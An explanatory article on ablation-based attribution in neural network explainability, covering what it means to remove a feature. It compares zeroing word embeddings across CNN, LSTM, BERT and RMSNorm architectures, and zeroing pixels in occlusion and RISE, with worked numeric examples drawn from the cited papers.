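# Removing words by zeroing their embeddings and removing pixels by setting them to zero in explanation experiments

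## What it means to remove a feature in an explanation experiment

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the sentence is favourable or that the photograph shows a dog. It does this using a very large number of learned weights, and reading the weights rarely shows which parts of the input mattered. A common way to find out, called ablation, is to remove part of the input, run the network again and compare the two outputs. Most networks cannot run on an input with a missing part, so the experimenter has to replace that part with something. Experimenters often use zeros, either by setting pixels to zero or by setting every number that represents a word to zero.

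The examples below come from two experiments. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, studied networks that grade the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. One sentence, "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", has the correct label "strongly positive". Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, gave an image classifier a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball.

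A feature is any part of such an input that the experimenter scores or removes as a unit, such as a word of the review, a pixel of the photograph, or a square of pixels. An attribution is a number measuring how much one feature contributed to one output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) formally defines an attribution method as one that takes an input with N features and one chosen output and returns N numbers. A feature's number is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. For the positive label, "smartest" should have a positive attribution and "bonehead" a negative one. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, "bonehead" did have a negative attribution, because their best network graded the sentence more accurately once they had erased the word.

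The baseline is the value that replaces a removed feature. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, but zero, black, random noise or an average colour are also possible.

### The leave-one-out score

To find out whether an image classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a dog and a ball and recorded the probability of the class "pomeranian" at each position. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. This method is called occlusion. Around 2016 researchers applied the idea to text, including Li and colleagues in their erasure study and Arras, Horn and colleagues in the "word deleting" experiment of *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) also deleted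 words, by setting each deleted word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to zero.

The simplest attribution that such an experiment yields is the leave-one-out score. Write f(x) for the output of interest on the full input x. Then

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by the baseline).

Suppose a classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and this falls to 0.55 when a baseline replaces "smartest". The score of "smartest" is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. If replacing "bonehead" instead raises the probability to 0.96, its score is 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06.

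The definition of removing a feature includes the baseline, which is the value that replaces the feature. A toy model from Ancona and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. The model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. For investments of $100,000 and $1,000, it predicts $115,000. With a zero baseline, the first investment scores $105,000 and the second $10,000. If the baseline for the first is instead $95,000, perhaps because most investors put in about that much, its score falls to $5,250 and the ranking reverses, although the model is the same. Zero is a natural baseline for money because it means nothing was invested. It is less clear whether zero means anything comparable for a pixel or a word.

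The score also measures the effect of removing each feature alone. If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "a masterpiece", removing either word alone may hardly change the output, and both may score near zero even though the output depends on them. Removing larger units helps, but the size of the unit affects the result. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with grey squares of several sizes, and the attributions concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

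### Why something has to fill the gap

A trained network computes its output from a complete input. The classifier of Zeiler and Fergus takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers, and its first layer multiplies each number by learned weights. None of the values a pixel can take means "no pixel here". Many language models accept sentences of any length, so an experimenter can delete a word and close the gap. But this moves every later word to a new position and puts words side by side that were apart in the original, so the model loses more information than the deleted word carried.

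Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, say that an experimenter needs a subset function in place of the original function. A subset function produces an output from any subset of the features and ignores the values of the rest. The experimenter usually builds it from the existing model, and it should agree with that model when no feature is missing. Replacing the missing features with zeros meets both conditions, but blurring them fails the first because a blurred region still depends on the original pixel values.

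These conditions are weak, because any constant satisfies them, whether black or bright pink, and they don't guarantee anything about how the network will respond to it. Covert and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, in which the output for an incomplete input is the model's average output over the values the missing features could take, given the features that remain. For the Pomeranian with a hidden face, that means averaging over plausible faces. They show that this is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It also takes a lot of computation, which largely explains why constants are popular.

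Replacing a feature with a constant can produce an input that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data. A dog with a flat square for a face is one example, and a sentence with an all-zero embedding in the middle may be another. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the model. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) applied a scene classifier to ordinary photographs from a collection it was not trained on, and they treated those photographs as outside the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise measures how far an ablated image is out-of-distribution for the specific model under study, not just how unusual its pixel values are.

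The two outputs compared in a leave-one-out score may differ because the network lost information it was using or because the filler is unusual input. The score doesn't separate these effects. In later experiments on image and language models, the effect of the filler was sometimes large.

### Three separate choices

Covert and colleagues examined 26 explanation methods and found that three choices specify each one: how the method removes features, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the results. "We removed each feature and measured its importance" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment. The choices are independent, so any option for one can go with any option for the others. In the same paper, they built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining these options.

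Researchers can remove a feature by setting it to zero or another constant, blurring it, replacing it with samples from a generative model, averaging over plausible values, or training a separate model without it. They can then measure the probability of one class, the model's error on one example, or its error over a whole dataset. They can also measure activity inside the model. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, tracked a group of units in the network's fifth layer as well as the final output. On a photograph of a car, those units responded most to the lettering, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. Researchers can summarize the results as a leave-one-out score, an average over many combinations of removed features, or a short list of the most important features.

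Four of the methods in the survey put zeros in place of removed features:

| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction for one input | Change when one feature goes |
| CXPlain | Zeros | Error on one input | Change when one feature goes |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction for one input | Average output when the feature stays |
| INVASE | Zeros, which the model also saw in training | Expected error on one input | A small set of features that keeps the error low |

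The original occlusion experiment used a grey square, which was not necessarily zero to the network. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture before it entered the network, so a patch would arrive as zeros only if it matched that average colour. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by thousands of random masks that dim some regions all the way to zero, and scores a pixel by the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. INVASE differs from the other three methods because its model is trained with zeros marking missing data, and can learn to treat them that way.

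LIME for images and the Masking Model method replace features with a constant that the user chooses, which is often grey but can be zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, two widely used gradient-based attribution methods, compare the input with a baseline. Ancona and colleagues note that users often set this baseline to zero.

Separating these choices helps explain why two methods produce different attributions. Occlusion and PredDiff use the same model output and summarise it in the same way, but PredDiff replaces removed pixels with values that fit the surrounding ones. If their attributions for the same model differ, the difference therefore comes from the removal step. Comparing RISE with PredDiff would not support that conclusion, because their summaries differ too.

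### Testing attributions that came from another method

Besides producing attributions, ablation can test those from other methods, including methods that remove nothing, such as those based on gradients (the rates at which the output changes with small changes in the input). Different methods often highlight different pixels in the same image, and judging between them by eye is unreliable because people tend to prefer the picture that fits their expectations. Removing the highlighted features at least shows whether the output depends on them.

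A deletion curve does this step by step. The experimenter ranks the features by attribution, removes them from the top down, and plots the output:

deletion curve at step k = f(x with the k highest-ranked features replaced).

If the probability for the review goes from 0.90 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.20 as three words disappear, the ranking has found words that matter. Petsiuk and colleagues summarise the curve by the area beneath it, and a small area counts as good. An insertion curve runs the other way, from an input with everything removed:

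insertion curve at step k = f(emptied input with the k highest-ranked features restored).

If the emptied review scores 0.50 and restoring two words raises the score to 0.85, the ranking is again a good one, and for insertion a large area under the curve is good. Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillers for the two curves. For deletion they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They started insertion from a blurred image, because a classifier might mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon.

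Samek and colleagues had already run a test of the deletion kind in 2015, with random values as the filler. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of each image, and averaged the drop in output over the steps:

area over the perturbation curve = average over steps 0 to L of [f(x) − deletion curve at step k].

The four points of the curve for the review above average 0.4875, so the area over the curve is 0.90 − 0.4875 = 0.4125. They also removed squares in random order for comparison. On one of their three image collections, the attributions from sensitivity analysis, a gradient method, did worse than the random order.

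For text, the usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the passages behind their answers. Such a set of passages is a rationale. With f(x) as the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the rationale),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone).

If the rationale is "smartest" and "comedy" and the review scores 0.30 without them, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and a high value is good. If the two words alone score 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and a low value is good, despite the name. When the filler is the same, the 0.30 is one point on the deletion curve and the 0.85 is one point on the insertion curve. To avoid depending on one rationale length, DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, the words or pieces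 of words that a model takes as input.

Their results show why every such test needs a random control. On film reviews, LIME attributions had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check, attributions from the model's attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random scores. Without the control, 0.037 might be mistaken for a small but real effect.

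Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the review with both "brilliant" and "masterpiece", one of the words may be enough to support the verdict even though removing it changes little. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on these words or that they suffice for it, and the experimenter has to decide which claim to test.

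Papers differ even on whether a higher or lower score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to language models in steps of 5% of the tokens, but plots how often the predicted label flips instead of the class probability, so a larger area is better for deletion and a smaller one for insertion. The formula for comprehensiveness uses the word "without" but doesn't specify what replaces the removed words. One team may cut the words out and close the gap while another sets their embeddings to zero, and both will report the result as comprehensiveness.

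## Removing a word by zeroing its embedding

Deleting a word shortens the text, but zeroing its embedding only replaces the numbers that represent the word with zeros. The text keeps its original length, and the model still runs its computation at that position. In some architectures, the result of that computation is far from zero.

### The procedure

BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, processes all the tokens of a text together. One example text is the review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

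1. Tokenise the text. The tokeniser splits it into tokens and adds special tokens, in BERT's case a marker at each end. Rare words often become several tokens. If "bonehead" becomes "bone" and "head", the seven words give ten tokens, counting the two markers.
2. Look up the embeddings. Every token has a number, which selects a row of the model's embedding table. The result is a matrix E with one row per token, and in the smaller standard version of BERT each row holds 768 numbers.
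3. Zero every row that belongs to the word. For "bonehead" that means two rows. Zeroing only one would leave half the word in place.
4. Leave everything else alone, including the special tokens, the order of the rows and the attention mask, which is a list marking the positions that hold real text. Classifiers built on BERT usually take their answer from the position of the opening marker, so zeroing that row would disturb every prediction, whatever the text.
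5. Run the model on the edited matrix instead of on the token numbers.
6. Record the change in the output, then restore the rows before moving to the next word.

The leave-one-out score of a word w is then f(E) − f(E with the rows of w set to zero). Scoring the seven words takes eight runs, one for the intact text and one for each word. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes list the number of runs as a drawback of the method, since it grows with the length of the text. The word "the" occurs twice in the review, and the experimenter has to decide whether to treat the two occurrences as one feature or two. For a deletion curve, the experimenter usually computes the attributions once, on the intact text, and then zeroes words cumulatively.

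### Early experiments with convolutional and recurrent networks

Arras and colleagues used zeroing in 2016 to compare two attribution methods on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. The model was a convolutional network with 800 filters that slid along the text, each covering two neighbouring words at a time. It used ready-made word2vec embeddings of 300 numbers each and classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. One method, sensitivity analysis, scores a word by the squared gradient of the output with respect to the word's embedding. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the output backwards through the layers until each word has a positive or negative share.

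The test used the 4,963 posts with at least 100 tokens. On posts that the model had classified correctly, the team zeroed the highest-scoring words first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP scores, more slowly with sensitivity analysis, and most slowly when words were zeroed in random order. On misclassified posts, the team zeroed the lowest-scoring words first. Accuracy rose most with LRP, whose negative scores mark words that count against the correct topic. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random order. Its scores are never negative, so its lowest-scoring words are those with little influence.

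*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* extended the experiment to networks with filters one, two or three words wide and zeroed up to 50 words per post. The three networks were almost equally accurate on intact posts, at 79.75% to 80.19%, but the two with wider filters lost accuracy faster as the top-ranked words were zeroed. The paper attributes this to zeroing a word also making the meaning of its neighbours less clear to the classifier. This can't happen in a network with one-word filters, because no filter combines two words. Some of the steeper fall may therefore come from damage to the surrounding text, and a leave-one-out score for the zeroed word would include that damage.

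In that set-up, words missing from word2vec had zero vectors from the start, so the network was trained on some zero vectors. Deleting these words changed nothing, which could have weakened the random control, so the team ran a second control that deleted only words in word2vec. The two controls gave almost the same results. The team also normalised the input by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. The order of zeroing and normalising matters to anyone copying the set-up, because only a vector zeroed after normalisation still contains zeros when it reaches the filters.

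In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) zeroed words in a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time in each direction and carries a memory from word to word. The network rated the sentiment of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank on a five-point scale, with 46.3% accuracy. They used the 1,849 test sentences of ten or more words and zeroed up to five words in each. LRP again identified the influential words best, and sensitivity analysis again did worse than choosing words at random on the misclassified sentences.

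*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compares nine sets of attributions using the same network and sentences. This time the team removed up to three words per sentence by cutting them out and joining the remaining parts. A footnote adds that they also tried setting the embeddings to zero, which "gave us similar results". This is reassuring for this kind of experiment, but the footnote gives no figures for the zeroed version and concerns only the average accuracy of one small network after a few deletions. Two ways of removing words can produce similar average accuracy and still have different effects for many individual words.

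In the same paper, Arras and colleagues trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two marked numbers in a sequence and 50 more to subtract the second from the first, then computed leave-one-out scores by zeroing each position. For addition, the scores matched the two numbers almost perfectly. For subtraction, their correlation with the second number was −0.69, where a faithful attribution would give nearly −1, and on average the two relevant positions received only 25% of the total attribution. They suggest that the networks failed when one relevant number was missing because the training sequences had always contained exactly two. The training data support this explanation, since every position held one number with an absolute value of at least 0.5, so an all-zero position was out-of-distribution.

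In their erasure study, Li and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. Their score is the relative rise in −log P when a word is erased, where P is the probability of the correct label. The formula as printed has the opposite sign to the scores they report. Averaged over the test sentences containing it, "greatest" scored 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in the LSTM and 0.7 in the plain network, the same order as the networks' accuracy. Scores can be very large when the model is confident, because −log P is then close to zero. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, and a fall in P from 0.99 to 0.35 is enough to produce that. The −0.82 for "bonehead" could come from a rise in P from 0.30 to about 0.8.

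Li and colleagues did not specify how they erased a word. They defined erasing a single number within an embedding as setting it to 0, then applied the same formula to words. Arras and colleagues (2019) took this to mean replacing the word's embedding with a zero vector, which is plausible. But when Li and colleagues searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a prediction, they described the new input as "the remaining words", which would also fit cutting the erased words from the input.

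### Three operations that papers call "zero"

The phrase "we replaced the word with zero" can describe any of three operations.

**A zero vector.** The experimenter replaces the word's whole embedding with zeros, as in the procedure above.

The experimenter changes the word's token number to 0 before the lookup. The model then fetches row 0 of its embedding table, which is the embedding of an actual token. The 0 only identifies the row, and the values in that row need not be zero. Row 0 belongs to the padding token in BERT and to the exclamation mark in GPT-2, an early text-generating model. With GPT-2, the review therefore becomes "the smartest ! comedy of the summer", with one exclamation mark for each token of the removed word.

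**Zeroed dimensions.** The experimenter sets one number within an embedding to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Li and colleagues did this to find out which of the 50 numbers in a word's embedding a model uses for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. With GloVe, another ready-made collection of embeddings, number 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the model, number 26 dominated instead. Both numbers track how common a word is. The scores from this experiment help explain the embedding format but don't measure the importance of a word in a sentence. Adding up the scores of a word's 50 numbers wouldn't necessarily give the word's score, because one number can substitute for another.

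Software makes it easy to perform one of these operations while intending another. Captum is an open-source library of explanation methods for PyTorch models. Its general ablation tool, described in Captum's *Feature Ablation*, uses zero as the baseline if the user doesn't supply one, and treats every number in the input as a separate feature. If the input is a list of token numbers, the tool replaces them one at a time with 0, which is also a token number. A reply on GitHub about integrated gradients confirms that the zero default is "effectively PAD for BERT", meaning the padding token. Normally the attention mask makes BERT ignore padding tokens. Overwriting a token number doesn't change the mask, so BERT attends to a padding token in the middle of a sentence, which is an unusual input.

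Applying the tool to the embeddings solves that problem, but the version for a model's inner layers also ablates one number at a time by default, according to Captum's source code. For the review's ten tokens, this means 7,680 ablations, each zeroing one dimension. To zero a word's whole vector at once, the user has to supply a mask that groups all the numbers belonging to that word.

For language models, Captum also has input types that work with tokens or pieces of text. Captum's *Utilities* describes their defaults and a setting that exempts special tokens from ablation.

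| Input given to Captum | What the default changes | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | One token number becomes 0 | The embedding of token number 0 |
| Embeddings, no mask | One dimension becomes 0 | The word with one dimension missing |
| Embeddings, one group per word | All the word's dimensions become 0 | A zero vector |
| Text split into tokens | One token number becomes 0 | The embedding of token number 0 |
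| Text template | One segment becomes an empty string | A shorter text |

The documentation describes 0 as "commonly used for unknown token", the token for any word outside the vocabulary. That is true of some models, but not of BERT or GPT-2. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* advises against the approach in the first row of the table for large language models, on the grounds that users care about changes to the text and a list of token numbers is less meaningful.

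Zeroing an embedding is easily confused with substituting another token, as in an exchange about Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text-generating models. A user, JanAthmer, asked how to set the baseline to 0. Someone replied that Inseq used the unknown token, and that anyone wanting a "0-vector baseline" could edit the code to replace the unknown token's number with 0s. Because the edited value is a token number, this change would select token number 0 rather than set the embedding to zero. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, also erased words with the unknown token and said that an all-zero vector would serve the same purpose. Both hide the word, but the unknown token's embedding is learned, so it can lead to different outputs than a zero vector.

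### What a convolutional network computes

A filter in a convolutional network multiplies the numbers in the embeddings of a few neighbouring words by learned weights, then adds up the results and a learned constant called the bias. The networks of Arras and colleagues then set negative results to 0 and keep each filter's highest value across the text.

For a small example, let each embedding be a single number, with good = 2, film = 0.2 and dull = −1, and let the filter cover two words:

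filter value at position t = max(0, x_t + x_(t+1) + 0.5).

In "good film dull", the first pair gives 2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.7. The second gives 0.2 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.3, which becomes 0. The network keeps 2.7.

Zeroing "good" changes the first pair's value to 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, so the output is 0.7. Cutting "good" out leaves only the pair "film dull", and the output is 0. The zeroed word adds nothing to the sum, but it preserves the first pair, where the filter combines "film" with the bias.

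| Word removed | Output if zeroed | Score | Output if cut out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| film | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| dull | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |

The score of "film" is six times as large when the experimenter cuts the word out as when they zero its embedding. Cutting moves "dull" next to "good", and the filter now adds them together. Most of that score of 1.2 comes from this new pairing, which wasn't in the original text. Zeroing keeps the two words apart, so it is arguably cleaner for this network. But zeroing all three words still doesn't produce an empty input. The filter returns its bias of 0.5 at both positions, and an insertion curve would start from that value.

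The difference takes another form in an LSTM. At each word, the network updates its memory c:

new c = forget gate × old c + input gate × candidate.

The two gates are numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidate is the content that the network may add. All three depend on the current embedding, the network's previous state and biases. Zeroing the embedding removes only its contribution, and the network still updates its memory. Suppose, for simplicity, that the contributions of the previous state and the biases are also zero. The gates then equal 0.5 and the candidate equals 0, so each zeroed word halves the memory, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Deleting the words skips the updates and leaves the memory at 1. A trained LSTM can learn biases that preserve its memory much better, which may be one reason why Arras and colleagues found similar results for zeroing and deleting words.

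### What BERT computes

The next two calculations are derivations from the architecture, and they don't measure how far the output of any trained model moves.

BERT adds three embeddings for each token. The first represents the token, the second its position in the text, and the third the segment it belongs to, since BERT can take two texts at once. The sum then goes through layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the numbers in the vector and divides by their standard deviation:

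input to the first layer = LayerNorm(token + position + segment).

Zeroing a word's embedding leaves its position and segment embeddings in place, and layer normalisation scales their sum up to the usual size.

For example, suppose the token embedding is (3, −1, 0, −2) and the position and segment embeddings add up to (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The sum of all three is (3.1, −1.1, 0.1, −2.1), which has a standard deviation of 1.95, and normalisation changes it to about (1.59, −0.56, 0.05, −1.08). Zeroing the token embedding leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and normalisation changes it to (1, −1, 1, −1).

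Before normalisation, the zeroed word's vector is about a twentieth as long as the intact word's, but afterwards both have length 2. In BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers, both would have length √768, or about 27.7, before a learned rescaling that is the same for every token. In this example, the first layer therefore receives a full-sized vector that encodes "position 3, first segment" about twenty times as strongly as usual. Even if unimportant words tend to have small embeddings, layer normalisation removes much of the resulting difference in size.

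The outcome also depends on where in the model the experimenter writes the zeros. If they replace the sum of the three embeddings, normalisation has nothing to scale up and returns only its learned bias, which is the same at every position. If they replace the output of the normalisation, a zero vector enters the first layer, although that layer's biases soon add something to it. The phrase "zeroed BERT embeddings" in a paper could refer to either of these or to the procedure described at the start, which zeroes only the word embedding and leaves the position and segment embeddings intact.

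### What a model with RMS normalisation computes

Many later language models, including Llama 2, have a different design. They don't add position embeddings to the input. They mark position by rotating certain vectors inside each layer, a scheme called rotary positions. They replace layer normalisation with RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries without subtracting the average:

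RMSNorm(v) = g × v / √(mean of v² + ε),

where g is a learned list of scaling factors and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Their layers also have no biases. In such a model a zeroed token enters the first layer as an exact zero vector, and RMSNorm(0) = 0.

The first layer then computes three vectors for each token by multiplying its normalised vector by learned matrices. The query represents what the token looks for in other tokens, the key represents what it offers to them, and the value is the content it passes on. For the zeroed token,

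query = W_Q × 0 = 0, key = W_K × 0 = 0, value = W_V × 0 = 0.

Rotation leaves a zero vector unchanged, so the position makes no difference here.

All this looks like absence, but the attention step treats a score of zero as an ordinary score. When a token attends to others, its score for each of them is the product of its own query and the other token's key, divided by a constant. The attention weights come from the exponentials of the scores:

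weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens.

The zeroed token has a score of 0 whatever the query, and exp(0) = 1. Suppose a later token can attend to the zeroed token and two others, which have scores of 2 and 1. The zeroed token's weight is then 1 / (1 + 7.39 + 2.72) = 0.09. If the other two scores are −2 and −3, its weight is 1 / (1 + 0.14 + 0.05) = 0.84.

| Scores of the other two tokens | Weight of the zeroed token | Weights of the other two | Their weights if a mask hides the zeroed token |
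|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 9% | 67% and 24% | 73% and 27% |
| −2 and −3 | 84% | 11% and 4% | 73% and 27% |

The zeroed token adds no content because its value is zero, but it still takes attention weight from the other tokens, which shrinks the output of the attention step by the same share. In the second case, the later token receives only 16% of what it would have received with the zeroed token hidden. The size of this reduction depends on the remaining words' scores, so zeroing the same word can have a mild effect in one sentence and a severe one in another.

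The token doesn't stay empty. Its own query is zero, so it gives every token it can attend to a score of 0 and spreads its attention evenly. In a model that processes text from left to right, these are the tokens before it and itself. If it is the fourth token, the attention step computes

(value 1 + value 2 + value 3 + 0) / 4,

multiplies this average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the zero vector. The token now holds an even blend of what came before it. The second half of the layer, a feed-forward network, begins with RMS normalisation, which scales the blend up to the usual size however small it was. From the second layer on, the token has an ordinary query, key and value. Rotation affects it like any other token, and later words can take content from it. The identity of the removed word is gone, and a summary of its left-hand context has filled the position.

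The exception is a token with nothing before it. It can attend only to itself, its value is zero, and the usual feed-forward network without biases returns zero for a zero input. It therefore remains a zero vector through every layer, and later tokens still attend to it with a score of 0 before the softmax. Most such models begin every text with a special start token, so the exception doesn't apply to the first word as long as the experimenter doesn't zero the start token. In a model without a start token, zeroing the first word of a review is a different intervention from zeroing the second, so the two words' importance scores aren't strictly comparable.

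Small changes in design alter these results. If a model has biases in its query and key computations, the zeroed token's key equals the bias, and its score then varies with the query and the distance between the tokens. To hide the token from the other tokens completely, the experimenter would also have to change the attention mask, which is a different removal method.

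## Removing pixels by setting them to zero

An embedding table has to turn a word into numbers before a network can use it, but a pixel is already a set of numbers, usually one each for red, green and blue, so an experimenter can set them to zero directly in the photograph. However, image software normally rescales these numbers before the network receives them. Setting them to zero before the rescaling makes the pixel black, while doing so afterwards usually makes it a shade of grey.

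### The procedure

The example here is the photograph of the Pomeranian, at 224 by 224 pixels.

1. Choose the unit to remove. It can be a single pixel, a square patch or a segment, which is an irregular region that an algorithm has outlined because its pixels look alike.
2. Build a binary mask M, a grid the size of the photograph with 0 at the pixels to remove and 1 everywhere else.
3. Multiply the photograph x by the mask, pixel by pixel, using the same mask for all three colours.
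4. Run the network on the result.
5. Record the change, f(x) − f(M × x), and give that score to every pixel in the unit.
6. Go back to the intact photograph and repeat with the next unit.

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, give the general form of step 3:

masked image = M × x + (1 − M) × baseline image.

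When the baseline is zero, the second term disappears, so code that zeroes pixels may contain only a multiplication. In that case, searching the code for the word "baseline" will find nothing.

The number of runs depends on how many pixels are removed at once. Removing one pixel at a time takes 50,176 runs, plus one for the intact photograph. Xplique, an explanation library from DEEL, zeroes side-by-side squares of 3 by 3 pixels by default, which takes about 5,500 runs. *Model Interpretability using Captum*, a short PyTorch tutorial, uses a window of 45 by 45 pixels that moves 9 pixels at a time. The window has 21 positions in each direction, so this takes 441 runs.

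Those windows overlap, so a pixel near the centre lies under 25 of them and a corner pixel under only one. Captum averages the changes from all the windows that cover a pixel. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds them up instead, then divides the whole map by its total. With a sliding window, this tends to favour central pixels because more windows cover them. The paper also records the relative drop, 1 − f(M × x) / f(x), so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as 0.5.

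The tutorial's window also covers all three colour channels. A window covering one channel would remove only the red, green or blue component and leave a tinted square. Ancona and colleagues likewise set all three colour values of a pixel to zero together.

### RISE

Occlusion hides one region at a time. RISE, the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides about half the photograph in each run and averages over N runs:

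score of pixel i = [f(M₁ × x) × M₁(i) + … + f(M_N × x) × M_N(i)] / (N × average mask value).

Here M₁(i) is the value of the first mask at pixel i. Each mask that keeps the pixel adds the network's output to the pixel's score, and the other masks add nothing.

To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues start with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells, and crop a 224 by 224 pixel piece at a random position. They avoid masking each pixel independently because slight changes to individual pixels can cause large swings in a classifier's output, and because there would be so many possible masks that a good estimate would need far more runs. They use 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, two common convolutional classifiers.

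RISE scores don't have the same zero point as leave-one-out scores. Suppose the photograph has three regions, the face, the ball and the grass, and the classifier gives "pomeranian" a probability of 0.9 whenever the face is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Over all eight possible masks, the scores are:

| Region | Leave-one-out score | RISE score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ball | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.5 |

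The ball and the grass have no influence on the output, yet RISE gives each a score of 0.5, the average output over all masks. Only the differences between pixels' scores are informative. A RISE map can't show directly that a region lowered the output for the class, though a score below the average would suggest it.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding window of 64 by 64 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-50, the area under the deletion curve was 0.108 with RISE and 0.142 with the window, and the area under the insertion curve was 0.727 with RISE and 0.662 with the window. RISE did better on both, but it used 8,000 runs per photograph, while moving the window 8 pixels at a time takes 441. The window was also twice as wide as a RISE cell. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show how much of RISE's advantage comes from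 the random combinations.

Even 8,000 masks may be too few. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, using 32,768 new masks each time, and the three maps agreed to within their chosen threshold for only 389 photographs. The maps disagreed for a photograph of several goldfish. They suggest that the output stayed high whichever parts the mask covered, because at least one fish was nearly always visible when half the photograph was hidden. When they kept only a tenth of the grid cells, the maps agreed. RISE users can check for this problem by repeating the run with new random masks.

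*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 masks made from 8-by-8 grids, as a control for methods that read a network's internal layers. The paper's formula omits the division by the average mask value, which changes the size of the scores but not their order, as long as the average is the same at every pixel.

### Which colour zero represents

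The pre-trained classifiers that PyTorch distributes expect normalised input. The software scales each colour to between 0 and 1, subtracts the average for that colour and divides by its standard deviation:

red = (red − 0.485) / 0.229, green = (green − 0.456) / 0.224, blue = (blue − 0.406) / 0.225.

If the experimenter zeroes a pixel before normalisation, the pixel is black, and the network receives about (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80). If the experimenter zeroes it afterwards, the network receives (0, 0, 0), which corresponds to the average colour, a slightly warm grey of about (124, 116, 104) on the usual 0 to 255 scale. With other kinds of scaling, zero corresponds to other colours.

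| Numbers that the mask multiplies | Colour of a zeroed pixel |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255, or 0 to 1 | Black |
| −1 to 1 | Mid-grey, about (128, 128, 128) |
| Values after ImageNet normalisation | Average colour, about (124, 116, 104) |
| Values after subtracting an average image | The average image's colour at that position |

Ancona and colleagues scaled their images to between −1 and 1, so zero was mid-grey, which is close to the average colour for photographs. In their images of handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1, so setting a background pixel to zero added a faint mark.

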